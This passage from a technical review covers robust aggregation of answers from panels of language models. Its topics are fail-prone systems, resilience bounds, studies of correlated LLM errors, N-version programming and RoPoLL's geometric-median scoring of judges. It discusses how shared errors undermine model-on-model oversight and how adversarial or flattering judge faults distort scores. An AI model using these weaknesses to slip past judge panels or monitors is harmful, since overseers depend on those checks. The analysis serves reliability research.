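Counting pairs gives a correct upper limit on how often a majority of 13 answers can be wrong. With p = 0.05 and a correlation of 0.08, any two answers are wrong together with probability 0.0063. There are 78 pairs, so on average 0.49 pairs per action are wrong together. A wrong majority contains at least seven wrong answers, and therefore at least 21 such pairs, so it can occur on at most 0.49/21, or 2.3 per cent, of actions. It might also never occur, if the correlation came entirely from mistakes that two or three models share. The reported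 correlation is therefore compatible with anything from zero to about 23,000 wrong majorities per million actions.

An appendix explains that the error rates in the paper's results come directly from the binomial formula for independent errors, so they don't show what happens when errors are correlated. (For 13 answers, the formula gives about 1.0 per million, but the appendix has 3.4.) The paper also assumes that wrong answers seldom coincide. If there are k possible answers, it assumes the probability that all the wrong answers are the same is at most 1/(k − 1). For a yes-or-no question, k is 2 and the limit is 1, so the assumption excludes nothing.

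Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the models share. Requesting more answers when the votes are split cannot help either, because models that share an error agree with each other.

### Listing who can fail together

Long before language models, computer scientists had a better way to describe dependent faults than a single number f. The designer lists the sets of participants that might fail together.

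Malkhi and Reiter (1998), in *Byzantine quorum systems*, introduced the fail-prone system for data replicated across many servers. It is a list of sets of servers, none contained in another, at least one of which contains all the servers that are actually faulty. The usual assumption of at most f faults is the special case in which the list consists of every set of f servers. Their reasons for allowing other lists carry over easily to language models. An attacker may compromise servers together if they share a location, an administrator, or the same hardware and software.

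The familiar limits on f then become conditions on how the sets overlap. For a trusted aggregator, the condition n > 2f becomes

no two sets on the list cover all participants.

Robust aggregation requires that no two potentially faulty sets together cover all participants, for the same reason that it requires n > 2f. If two such sets did cover everyone, the members of one could disagree with everyone else, and the aggregator could not tell which side was faulty.

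The condition is also sufficient for combining single numbers. For each set on the list, the aggregator leaves out that set's reports and computes the range of the rest. No two sets on the list cover everyone, so any two of these ranges have a report in common. If every two intervals on a line overlap, they all share a point, so the aggregator can output a value that lies in every range. One of the ranges leaves out all the faulty participants, so the output lies within the range of the honest reports.

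Where participants exchange unsigned messages without a trusted aggregator, n > 3f becomes

no three sets on the list cover all participants.

This is because, if three sets on the list covered everyone, the three-processor argument for n > 3f would apply, with A, B and C standing for those sets.

Cryptographers call these conditions Q2 and Q3. They come from Hirt and Maurer's work on secure multiparty computation, in which participants jointly compute a result without revealing their inputs to one another. In *Player simulation and general adversary structures in perfect multiparty computation* (2000), they proved that perfect security against corrupt participants who only spy is possible exactly when Q2 holds, and against those who can also misbehave, exactly when Q3 holds. According to Hirt and Tschudi (2013), Q2 is enough even against misbehaviour if the protocol may rely on cryptography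 or accept a very small probability of failure.

#### A panel of four families

Suppose ten models belong to four families with 4, 2, 2 and 2 members, and that any one family may fail as a whole. The three largest families together contain only eight models, so Q3 holds, and the ten models can reach agreement by exchanging unsigned messages. A designer who uses a plain count has to set f = 4 to cover the failure of the largest family, and then needs at least 13 participants. The count requires more participants because it also covers cases the designer considers impossible, such as two models from one family failing along with two from another.

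The saving in participants grows with the size of the largest family. If that family has six members instead of four, it makes up half of a panel of 12, and the plain count would require 19 participants. Q3 still holds because the three largest families together leave out two models. But the ordinary median no longer has a guarantee, since half of the reports may be faulty.

The range method still works on such a panel. Suppose the six related models all report 9, and the other six report values between 4.8 and 5.3. If the aggregator leaves out the large family, the remaining range is 4.8 to 5.3, but if it leaves out any other family, the range extends up to 9. The values common to all the ranges lie within 4.8 to 5.3, so the result agrees with the smaller families. The aggregator can rely on them because the designer has assumed that three families never fail together.

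Some tasks need more than four families. In the storage systems that Malkhi and Reiter study, a client cannot distinguish a slow server from a faulty one, so it has to finish reading or writing without waiting for every server. A write may miss one fail-prone set, and a later read may miss another. If the stored data carry signatures, at least one honest server must take part in both operations, so no three fail-prone sets may together cover all the servers. Without signatures, the honest servers that took part in both must also not all fit within one fail-prone set, because otherwise the client could not rule out that they had invented the value. No four fail-prone sets may then cover all the servers, which corresponds to n > 4f and requires at least five families if any one of them may fail.

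Both of these methods rely on signatures or on a client that knows the list. Malkhi and Reiter also consider clients that do not know the list and accept the most common reply. These systems need n ≥ 5f when the only limit on faults is their number, f. Keeping the list from clients may help, because the list would show an attacker which combinations of failures the system cannot withstand.

#### Cores and survivor sets

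Dependent faults can also be described by which participants keep working. In *Coping with Dependent Process Failures*, Junqueira, Marzullo and Voelker object to the usual assumption that processes fail independently and with equal probability. Their model uses cores and survivor sets. A core is a minimal group reliable enough that at least one member can be expected to stay correct. A survivor set is a minimal group that may contain all the correct participants.

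In the panel with families of 4, 2, 2 and 2, each of the 36 pairs of models from different families forms a core. Two models from the same family do not, because they may fail together. The survivor sets are the groups that remain when one family is removed, so they contain six, eight, eight and eight models. Each survivor set consists of the models outside one fail-prone set, so a list of survivor sets is equivalent to a fail-prone system.

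A designer can also derive cores from failure probabilities. Suppose each family fails on 1 per cent of questions, independently of the other families. Two models from different families then fail together on one question in 10,000. If the designer accepts that risk, two such models form a core. A target of one in a million requires three models from three families.

In *Synchronous Consensus for Dependent Process Failures*, Junqueira and Marzullo use this description in place of the assumption that at most t of n processes fail. Accounting for correlations makes agreement faster, and makes it possible in some systems where the plain count rules it out. The panel of ten is such a system if the count has to allow for four faults.

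#### What the list has to get right

These results assume that only the combinations of faults on the list can occur, so their guarantees may not hold if the list is incomplete. Suppose any two of the four families might fail together, perhaps because all four were trained on the same web pages. The list then consists of every pair of families. Two such pairs can cover the whole panel, so even Q2 does not hold, and no aggregator has a guarantee.

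A complete list may also be too long to use. If any ten of 30 participants may be faulty, the list contains about 30 million sets. Hirt and Maurer showed that for some lists, the length of every secure protocol grows exponentially with the number of participants. Grouping participants into families keeps the list short, but this assumes that developers' names or model lineages identify which participants fail together.

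To protect against shared mistakes, the method must also count mistaken models as faulty. A list of families then guarantees a result near the correct reports as long as all the mistaken and malicious models belong to one family. In the panel that combined honest mistakes with an attack, one family on the list would have to include both mistaken models and both attackers.

### Resilience, a condition without independence

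Krum's theory assumes that honest vectors are independent, while the robustness coefficient needs no assumption about probabilities. *Resilience* (Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant, 2017) identifies a property of the honest reports that makes their mean recoverable and does not involve independence. A set of reports S is (σ, ε)-resilient around a point μ if deleting any subset containing at most a fraction ε of S leaves reports whose mean is within σ of μ.

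If a fraction ε of all n reports is faulty, with ε below one half, the aggregator can search for any set of (1 − ε)n reports that is resilient with a small σ and output its mean. This set and the honest set must have at least (1 − 2ε)n reports in common. Those common reports make up all but a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of either set, so by resilience their mean is within σ of both the output and μ. The output is therefore at most

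2σ

from μ, where σ is the resilience of the honest reports to the loss of a fraction ε/(1 − ε) of them.

The proof uses only the size of the overlap and the definition of resilience, so the honest reports may depend on one another in any way that leaves them resilient. Independent sampling is one way to obtain a resilient set. If the variance is at most v in every direction, σ is of the order of √(εv), regardless of dimension. A cruder condition, that no two honest reports are far apart, gives a worse result in high dimensions because the largest distance between reports usually grows with the dimension. The general method takes exponential time because it searches through all large subsets, but Steinhardt and colleagues also give efficient algorithms for some cases.

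For the panel with four 7s, the method has to allow for losing two of the five honest reports. Losing the two honest 7s shifts the honest mean the most, from 5.82 to 5.03. So σ is 0.79, and the guarantee allows an error of up to 1.57. The most resilient set of five reports contains the four 7s and the 5.3, so the output is 6.66, which is 0.84 from the honest mean.

Unlike the robustness coefficient, resilience can account for an error that honest reports share, because the point μ can be the truth instead of the mean of the honest reports. The definition requires σ to be at least the distance from the honest mean to μ, so the guarantee then includes any shared error. In the example, the honest reports are resilient around the correct score of 5 with σ = 1.43, which limits the total error to 2.87, and the actual error is 1.66. But nobody can calculate this σ from the reports alone, because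 it depends on the truth.

Steinhardt and colleagues also prove a bound for when the good reports are a minority. If they make up a fraction α of the total, the aggregator can divide the reports into at most 2/α nearly separate groups and choose one at random. With probability at least α/2, the mean of that group is close to the mean of the good reports, within 16/α times the most that the good reports' mean can move when a fraction α/4 of them is removed. For α = 1/3, this means up to six candidates and a factor of 48, which is too loose to be useful for a small panel. Keeping several candidates is more practical. If most models share one mistake and a minority avoid it, no rule can identify the correct group from the reports, but a rule can return both groups' answers so that someone who can check them can choose.

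## How often language models make the same mistakes

Accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. With independent errors, two models agree on 82 per cent of yes-or-no questions if each is 90 per cent accurate, but on only 50 per cent if each is right half the time. A study of shared error therefore has to correct for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

### Measuring shared mistakes

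One correction is to look only at questions that both models get wrong and count how often they give the same wrong answer. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that each pick among these at random would agree 1/3 of the time. With ten options, this chance level is 1/9.

In practice, some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one attracts 80 per cent of the wrong answers and the other two attract 10 per cent each, two models that err independently will choose the same wrong option with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for this by using the remaining models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question match. The adjustment helps identify pairs that are unusually alike. When a panel of models votes, the unadjusted rate matters more,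 because a tempting option can win whether or not the models are related.

On a yes-or-no question, two models that are both wrong always give the same answer, so this measure is useless for verdicts. Researchers use the correlation between errors instead, or a close relative called error consistency:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Here "observed" is the fraction of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that fraction would be if the models had the same accuracies but made errors independently. If the two models are equally accurate, error consistency equals the correlation between their errors.

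Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) object in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Their measure, CAPA, uses the same formula but counts only identical answers as agreement. Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 60 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 20 per cent, including 15 per cent on which they choose the same wrong option. Observed agreement is 0.75, expected agreement is 0.7² + 0.3²/3 = 0.52, and CAPA is (0.75 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.48. If the models never chose the same wrong option, CAPA would drop to 0.17, while error consistency would stay at 0.52. When models assign probabilities to the options, CAPA uses those probabilities, so two models that narrowly favour different options do not count as disagreeing completely.

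### Hundreds of models on the same questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42 per cent of the time on the Hugging Face questions, against 13 per cent expected by chance, and 60 per cent of the time on Helm. This agreement was above chance for every pair of models on Hugging Face and for 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm.

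The researchers then estimated how many percentage points different factors add to this rate, as shown in the table. The last row is calculated from their regression coefficients and compares a pair of accurate models with a pair of average accuracy.

| Factor | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.5 |

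On Helm, accuracy matters far more than a shared developer to how often two models make the same mistakes. Models can also be closely related even when their developers differ. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. The effect of a shared developer was too small to distinguish from zero.

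Using CAPA, Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Kim and colleagues suggest another possible reason, which is that some wrong answers are closer to the right one and better models may choose them more often.

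Shared mistakes also distort the grades that one model gives another. In tests by Kim and colleagues, a grader overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. Goel and colleagues found that graders favoured models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

### Repeated samples from one model

The simplest panel is one model answering the same question several times. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unknown quantities. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models. By the effective-number formula, 30 answers from one model are equivalent to about 1.1 independent estimates, and 30 answers from different models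 to about 1.65.

Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether polling language models makes their answers more truthful. They took 25 samples per question from each of five open models and also pooled all 125 votes. Each question had two possible answers, and the questions covered facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. None of five voting rules, including weighting by stated confidence, consistently beat a single sample. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, which makes a model's choice of words more random, changed the model's most common answer in only 2.9 per cent of cases.

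The tests were small, with 100 questions in three of the sets and 35 in the fourth. On the factual questions, one model's accuracy rose from 74 per cent for a single sample to 80 per cent for its majority vote, with a margin of error of about eight points. The results are therefore compatible with modest gains from voting, but not with anything like independence between samples, since 25 independent votes with 74 per cent accuracy would produce a correct majority 99.5 per cent of the time.

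The 35 expert questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, and the models' majority votes were right on 9 to 29 per cent of them. The exam's compilers had filtered out questions that leading models of the time could answer, so majority votes would be wrong less often on ordinary questions.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models 10,000 strings of random characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would predict, scoring up to 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score corrects for how often each model picks each letter, so a shared tendency to pick B would not explain the agreement. These questions had no correct answer, so shared knowledge cannot be the only reason models respond alike.

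### Families and developers

The evidence that using models from different families reduces shared errors is mixed. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found clear family effects among 12 models on medical questions and 13 on general knowledge. They assume that each model errs when a hidden, normally distributed score falls below a threshold, and they report the correlation between these scores, which is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. For two models that are wrong half the time, a hidden correlation of 0.55 corresponds to an error correlation of 0.37.

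By contrast, *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that models with the same pre-training lineage agreed slightly less on errors than models with different lineages. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference in agreement when they compared Gemini models with one another and with leading models from other companies.

| Study | Measure | Same family or developer | Different |
|---|---|---|---|
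| Turkmen and colleagues, medical questions | Hidden correlation | 0.7–0.8 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Turkmen and colleagues, general knowledge | Hidden correlation | about 0.8 | 0.6–0.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models as judges | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| *A Jury, Not an Electorate* | Agreement on errors | 42.0% | 43.9% |

Accuracy may account for part of the disagreement. In the medical test by Turkmen and colleagues, the four most accurate models all came from OpenAI, so the effects of family and accuracy are hard to separate. "Family" is also a loose term that can mean two versions of one model or two models trained separately by the same company.

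#### Leading models in 2026

Hossain and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that level, any two of them are both wrong on about 5 per cent of the pairs, compared with 0.6 per cent if their errors were independent. The errors of ten judges built from smaller open-weight models had an average correlation of about 0.2.

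Mistakes in the reference answers could produce some of this correlation. Suppose judges err independently on 4 per cent of pairs, and the reference answer is itself wrong on 4 per cent. When the reference is wrong, nearly all the judges disagree with it. Each judge then appears to be 92 per cent accurate, and the apparent errors of any two judges have a correlation of 0.46, although their actual errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10 per cent of the reference answers barely changed the correlation among the ten weaker judges. But those judges make many mistakes of their own, so the result may not hold for accurate judges.

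The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of an open-weight model was only 0.07. Their different error rates, 11 per cent and 34 per cent, limit the correlation to at most 0.49, but 0.07 is still far below that.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable because the forecasters' errors all depend on the same unpredictable outcomes. For example, if three forecasters all give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, their errors match perfectly however it lands. A fair comparison with people would therefore need both groups to answer the same questions.

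### How much a vote gains

Turkmen and colleagues measured how much additional models help. They turned the medical questions into 8,366 statements to judge true or false, and used 80 per cent of them to learn which verdict was more likely for each pattern of the models' answers. This method can use more information than a majority vote. The best single model misjudged about 17 per cent of statements, and the best panel, which had five models, misjudged 16.3 per cent.

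On general knowledge, the error was about 15 per cent for the best single model, 14.1 per cent for six models and 17.1 per cent for all 13. The increase from six models to 13 is partly an artefact of the method, because 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns of answers and the researchers had only 8,000 statements from which to learn what each pattern meant.

They also prove that, under their hidden-score assumption, the error has a floor that no number of models can remove. If every model has error rate e, below one half, and every pair has hidden correlation ρ, the floor is

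Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For e = 0.25 and ρ = 0.55, the floor is 18 per cent. The hidden scores have a common part, which acts as the difficulty of the question. On questions where it pushes each model's chance of error above one half, a larger panel only makes a wrong majority more certain.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but the models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. An operator can pick the best model in advance only by testing all of them on questions with trusted answers.

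### Tasks on which mistakes scatter

Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. If 40 per cent of a panel gives the right answer and the rest are spread across a dozen wrong ones, the right answer still gets the most votes. On yes-or-no questions, all the wrong votes go to the same answer, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call such questions the most favourable setting for polling.

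Aggregation works better on school mathematics problems with numerical answers. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an earlier result in which sampling several solutions from one model and taking the most common answer raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points. The paper also notes that this gain shrinks as models improve.

Even in mathematics, a model's wrong answers are sometimes the same. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined problems on which a model's most common answer was wrong. On MATH, a standard problem set, that answer made up 65 to 87 per cent of the wrong responses, depending on the model. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the range was 20 to 63 per cent. Different models also gave the same wrong answer to 53 per cent of the MATH problems that several of them missed.

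Errors are less dependent when models write formal specifications for computer programs. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports that two wrong specifications from the same model had the same meaning in 25 per cent of cases on one set of tasks and 10 per cent on another.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between different models to choose among 12 candidate answers from one strong model. Across seven sets of problems, this was 0.5 to 20 percentage points more accurate than choosing the most common answer among the 12.

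### Programs written independently

Software engineers also had to ask how often human programmers make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several people or teams write a program from the same specification, and a vote decides between the programs' outputs. The method depends on the programmers making different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, used 27 versions of one program to test whether independently written versions fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote the versions, according to Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. Each version was extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than expected. The engineer Jack Ganssle notes that each version ran on a million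 test inputs, and quotes the conclusion that independence can be rejected at the 99 per cent confidence level.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. They also stressed that they had tested only one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures, and their original conclusion was limited to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment". Voting can still improve on a single program when failures are correlated, though by less than if they were independent. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) compared the failure probabilities of multi-version systems and single programs.

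Programmers who never communicate can still fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Two versions written independently then both fail on a random input with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The probability that two versions fail on the same input exceeds the independent value, (E[θ])², unless every input is equally hard. For example, if θ, a version's chance of failing on a given input, is 0.1 on one input in 100 and zero on the rest, each version fails on average once in 1,000 inputs. Two versions fail together once in 10,000 inputs, 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The same reasoning applies to language models from different developers.

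N-version programming was always expensive, but language models have made extra versions cheap. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started to generate many programs from one specification, so whether those programs fail independently is a practical question again.

### Failures of nearly the whole panel

Most of these studies compare pairs of models on ordinary test questions, so they don't measure how often most of the models in a panel fail at once.

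Kim and colleagues studied larger groups by simulating employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a language model. If 20 employers chose independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used 20 different models, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the applicant was a poor fit for the job.

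Turkmen and colleagues counted how many of their 12 models were wrong on each medical statement. Their hidden-score model, fitted only to pairs of models, closely matched these counts. The match is reassuring for common failures but is weak evidence about rare ones, because the data contain few of them.

Measuring a panel's joint failure rate directly quickly becomes impractical as the rate falls. If a panel never fails as a whole on n randomly chosen questions, the 95 per cent upper limit on its joint failure rate is about 3/n. A panel with no joint failures on 1,000 questions could therefore still have a rate of 0.3 per cent. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the operator would need about three million questions with trusted answers and no joint failure on any of them.

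Multiplying the models' individual failure rates would require fewer questions, but it is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli considered this shortcut for safety-critical software at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments.

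The limit of 3/n also applies only to questions like those in the test. An attacker with access to the models can try questions until it finds one that most of them get wrong.

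## Robust scoring by panels of language-model judges

Judges on a panel share errors, but they also suffer ordinary faults such as malformed output, and a robust rule can limit the damage from those faults. RoPoLL, by Acharya and colleagues, keeps the panel from an earlier method and changes only the rule for combining scores, using the geometric median instead.

### The original panel

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using several smaller judges from different developers instead of one large judge. Their panel of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4. The researchers measured agreement with human graders by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On one set of factual questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627.

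Part of GPT-4's deficit came from its instructions, since its kappa rose to 0.725 when it was told not to overthink the task. On another set of questions, Haiku alone agreed with people slightly more than the panel did (0.873 against 0.867). The panel did reduce favouritism. On one test, each model that served as a judge scored itself more generously, relative to human grading, than any other judge scored it. The panel's deviations from the human scores varied less than those of any single judge.

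Verga and colleagues averaged the judges' scores only when scores ran from 1 to 5, although Acharya and colleagues describe the method simply as averaging. For verdicts of right or wrong, Verga and colleagues took the most common answer. With verdicts coded as zeros and ones, the most common answer is the median, so this part of the method was already robust. For the 1-to-5 scores, the choice of rule made little difference in their tests. Voting, with averaging when there was no majority, ranked the models in the same order as averaging alone.

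### How faults become fixed wrong scores

In RoPoLL's theory, judge i draws its score vector from a competent distribution with probability 1 − αᵢ and from a faulty one with probability αᵢ. The competent distribution's average is the true score y\*, while the faulty distribution can be anything. Statisticians call this model Huber contamination. The theory also requires the average fault rate α to be below one half.

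Many language-model faults produce the same or nearly the same wrong score every time, so averaging more of these scores does not bring the result closer to the truth. For example, the parser that extracts numbers from a judge's text substitutes zeros for missing fields, refusals and malformed output. A flattering judge gives scores close to the maximum, K.

The parser's zeros are avoidable, because the program can detect when it has failed to find a score, mark the report as missing and leave it out. Acharya and colleagues do this when they measure accuracy without injected faults. Kohli replaced unreadable verdicts, fewer than 0.1 per cent of all judgements, with random ones. Robust rules are more useful for faults that look like valid scores.

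Malformed outputs are not mainly a problem of small models either. Acharya and colleagues attribute their highest failure rate, 33 per cent, to the smallest judge, a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, but the chart in their workshop paper, which covers 13 judges including this one, shows no rate above 16 per cent. Adding three Claude models to these 13 raises the average failure rate from 3.4 to 6.0 per cent, so the three must average about 17 per cent, and one of them must have the 33 per cent rate.

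#### The bias of the mean

The model leads to a simple formula for the average error of the mean. If μᵢ is the average faulty score of judge i, the bias is

(1/N) × [α₁(μ₁ − y\*) + ... + α_N(μ_N − y\*)],

where N is the number of judges. When all judges have the same fault rate and the same faulty score μ, this is α(μ − y\*), whatever the size of the panel. If the panel enforces its scale, the bias on each attribute is at most αK.

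Suppose every judge scores answers from 0 to 4 but faultily returns 0 for 10 per cent of them. An answer worth 4 gets an average score of 3.6, and an answer worth 1 gets 0.9. Good answers lose more than bad ones, so the faults narrow the gap between them. The median of three judges is wrong only when at least two fail on the same answer. If their faults are independent, this happens for 2.8 per cent of answers, and the answer worth 4 loses only 0.11 points on average.

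### An error bound that does not shrink

For independent judges, RoPoLL's main theorem limits the distance between the geometric median and the true score. With probability at least 1 − exp(−Nβ²/2), this distance is at most

ρ × (1 − α − β) / √(1 − 2α − 2β),

where

ρ = σ × (3.6√d + √(8 log(2(1 − α)/β))).

Here d is the number of attributes, σ bounds the random error of a competent judge in any direction, and β is a margin the user can set anywhere between 0 and 1/2 − α. The logarithm is natural.

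The proof first shows that all but a fraction α + β of the reports probably lie within ρ of the true score. It then applies Minsker's bound, which limits how far the geometric median can be from a point that is close to most of the reports.

Adding judges raises the probability that most of them lie within ρ of the truth, but it does not reduce ρ, which reflects the error of a single judge. An abstract on the paper's ICML page still claims that the error falls in proportion to 1/√N. The full paper calls the original theorem incorrect and notes that simulations had contradicted it. It also states that its upper and lower bounds both contain a term that shrinks at this rate, but only the lower bound does.

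The constants make the theorem hard to use. With five attributes, α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the limit is about 13.5σ. No two score vectors on a scale from 0 to 4 are more than 8.9 apart, so the limit is informative only if σ is below about 0.66. With three judges, the limit holds with a probability of at least 6 per cent, and raising that minimum to 95 per cent takes 150 judges. The actual error can be much smaller. In the simulation described earlier, it settled at about σ.

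A separate theorem shows that every rule leaves some error. Two different true scores can produce exactly the same distribution of reports if the faulty reports offset the difference between the distributions of non-faulty reports. No rule can then distinguish the two scores, even with unlimited data. With 30 per cent faults, the proof implies that no rule can guarantee an average error below about 0.27σ, however many judges there are.

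### Experiments with injected faults

Acharya and colleagues collected scores from 13 open-weight models with 4 to 675 billion parameters. They used three benchmarks:

- HelpSteer 2 has 1,000 answers that trained human annotators scored from 0 to 4 on five attributes.
- UltraFeedback has 1,000 answers that GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5 on four attributes.
- HelpSteer 3 compares pairs of answers in several languages, and its target is a single number. The paper describes a set of 2,017 pairs, but a note on the released data gives 100 as the number used for the evaluation.

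From the 13 models they formed four panels of three, each with a combined 21 to 89 billion parameters. They then replaced individual scores with faulty ones, at rates from 0 to 50 per cent. The table shows the root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes. The first two rows are for HelpSteer 2, and the last two cover all the benchmarks.

| Injected fault | Faulty report | Error of the mean | Error of the geometric median |
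|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy-tailed, at 40% | The true score plus 10, plus Cauchy noise | about 4,951 | about 9.2 |
| Random extremes, at 30% | 0 or the maximum, chosen at random for each attribute | about 1.45 | 1.18 |
| Zeros, up to 50% | 0 on every attribute | within about 0.3 of the geometric median | within about 0.3 of the mean |
| Inverted, up to 50% | The maximum minus the true score | within about 0.3 of the geometric median | within about 0.3 of the mean |

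The benchmark experiments never tested flattery directly. The paper pairs flattery with the inverted scores, but a flattering judge gives a good answer a high score, while an inverted judge gives it a low one.

#### The heavy-tailed case

The largest gap in the table matters least in practice. Scores with an error of 9.2 are useless on a scale from 0 to 4, where always answering 2 would never be off by more than 2 points per attribute. The geometric median fails because the panels have only three members. When each score is faulty with probability 0.4, at least two of the three are faulty 35 per cent of the time.

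Clipping the scores to the scale would turn most of the faulty reports into 0 or 4, so the mean could no longer be wrong by thousands of points. Real judges' scores also stayed much closer to the scale, ranging from −1 to 4 in the released HelpSteer 2 data.

#### Faults that scatter and faults that agree

The random extremes are a better test because every faulty report is within the scale. A panel of three models with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 when its scores were combined by geometric median. Mistral-Large-3, a single model with 675 billion parameters, had an error of 1.55 at the same fault rate. Replacing that model with the panel's mean would reduce the error by about 0.10, and using the geometric median instead of the mean would reduce it by another 0.27.

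The geometric median does well here partly because random extreme scores seldom err in the same direction. Suppose the true score on two attributes is (2, 2). One judge reports it correctly, and two faulty judges report (4, 4) and (0, 4). The mean is (2, 3.33). The geometric median is about (2, 2.85), which is closer to the truth even though most of the panel is faulty.

Zeros all point the same way, and two of them outvote a correct judge completely. Suppose the honest judges on a panel of three all give the true score s, and each judge independently returns zero with probability r. The average squared error is

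s² × (r² + r(1 − r)/3) for the mean, and

s² × (3r² − 2r³) for the geometric median.

The mean and the geometric median are equally accurate at a fault rate of r = 1/6. The geometric median is more accurate below that rate, and the mean is more accurate above it. For an answer worth 3 and a fault rate of 30 per cent, the root-mean-square error is 1.20 for the mean and 1.39 for the geometric median. The same threshold applies to any fault that gives every faulty judge the same wrong score, including flattery and inversion.

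This calculation leaves out the honest judges' errors, but it helps explain why the rules performed so similarly in the last two rows of the table. Acharya and colleagues instead attribute the similarity to these faults preserving the mean, which their own bias formula contradicts. Replacing scores with zeros at rate r lowers the average score by r × y\*, and inversion preserves the average only for an answer at the midpoint of the scale.

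Larger panels would help the geometric median if the faults were independent. At a fault rate of 30 per cent, most of the judges would be faulty about 10 per cent of the time in a panel of nine, compared with 22 per cent in a panel of three. The experiments tested only panels of one to four judges. Accuracy improved as panels grew to three judges, and the effect of a fourth was too small to distinguish from the variation between panels.

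#### Without faults, and with harmless noise

On data without injected faults, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4 per cent higher than the mean's, with a median increase of 0.9 per cent. This increase is small given the protection against a single wild score. With three judges, it is also much smaller than the loss that large-sample theory gives for the median of independent normal errors, partly because neither the mean nor the geometric median removes error that the judges share.

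Acharya and colleagues also ran a control in which the injected scores were the true score plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, clipped to the scale. The mean performed slightly better than the geometric median, as theory predicts for such errors. This confirms that the geometric median's advantage in the other tests came from biased faults rather than imprecision.

Both rules became more accurate as the researchers injected more of this noise, which replaced real judges' scores with noisy versions of the truth. For these panels, the judges' ordinary mistakes therefore did more harm than noise of almost a full point on each attribute. The injected errors were independent of one another and nearly unbiased, whereas the real judges' errors may be correlated or biased.

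### The extension to correlated judges

RoPoLL's main theorem assumes that judges err independently, so Acharya and colleagues add a version for correlated ones. They call a judge's report good if the judge is not faulty and its score lies within ρ of the truth. If the correlation between any two judges' good reports is at most γ, the earlier limit on the error holds with probability at least

1 − 1 / (β² × effective number of reports),

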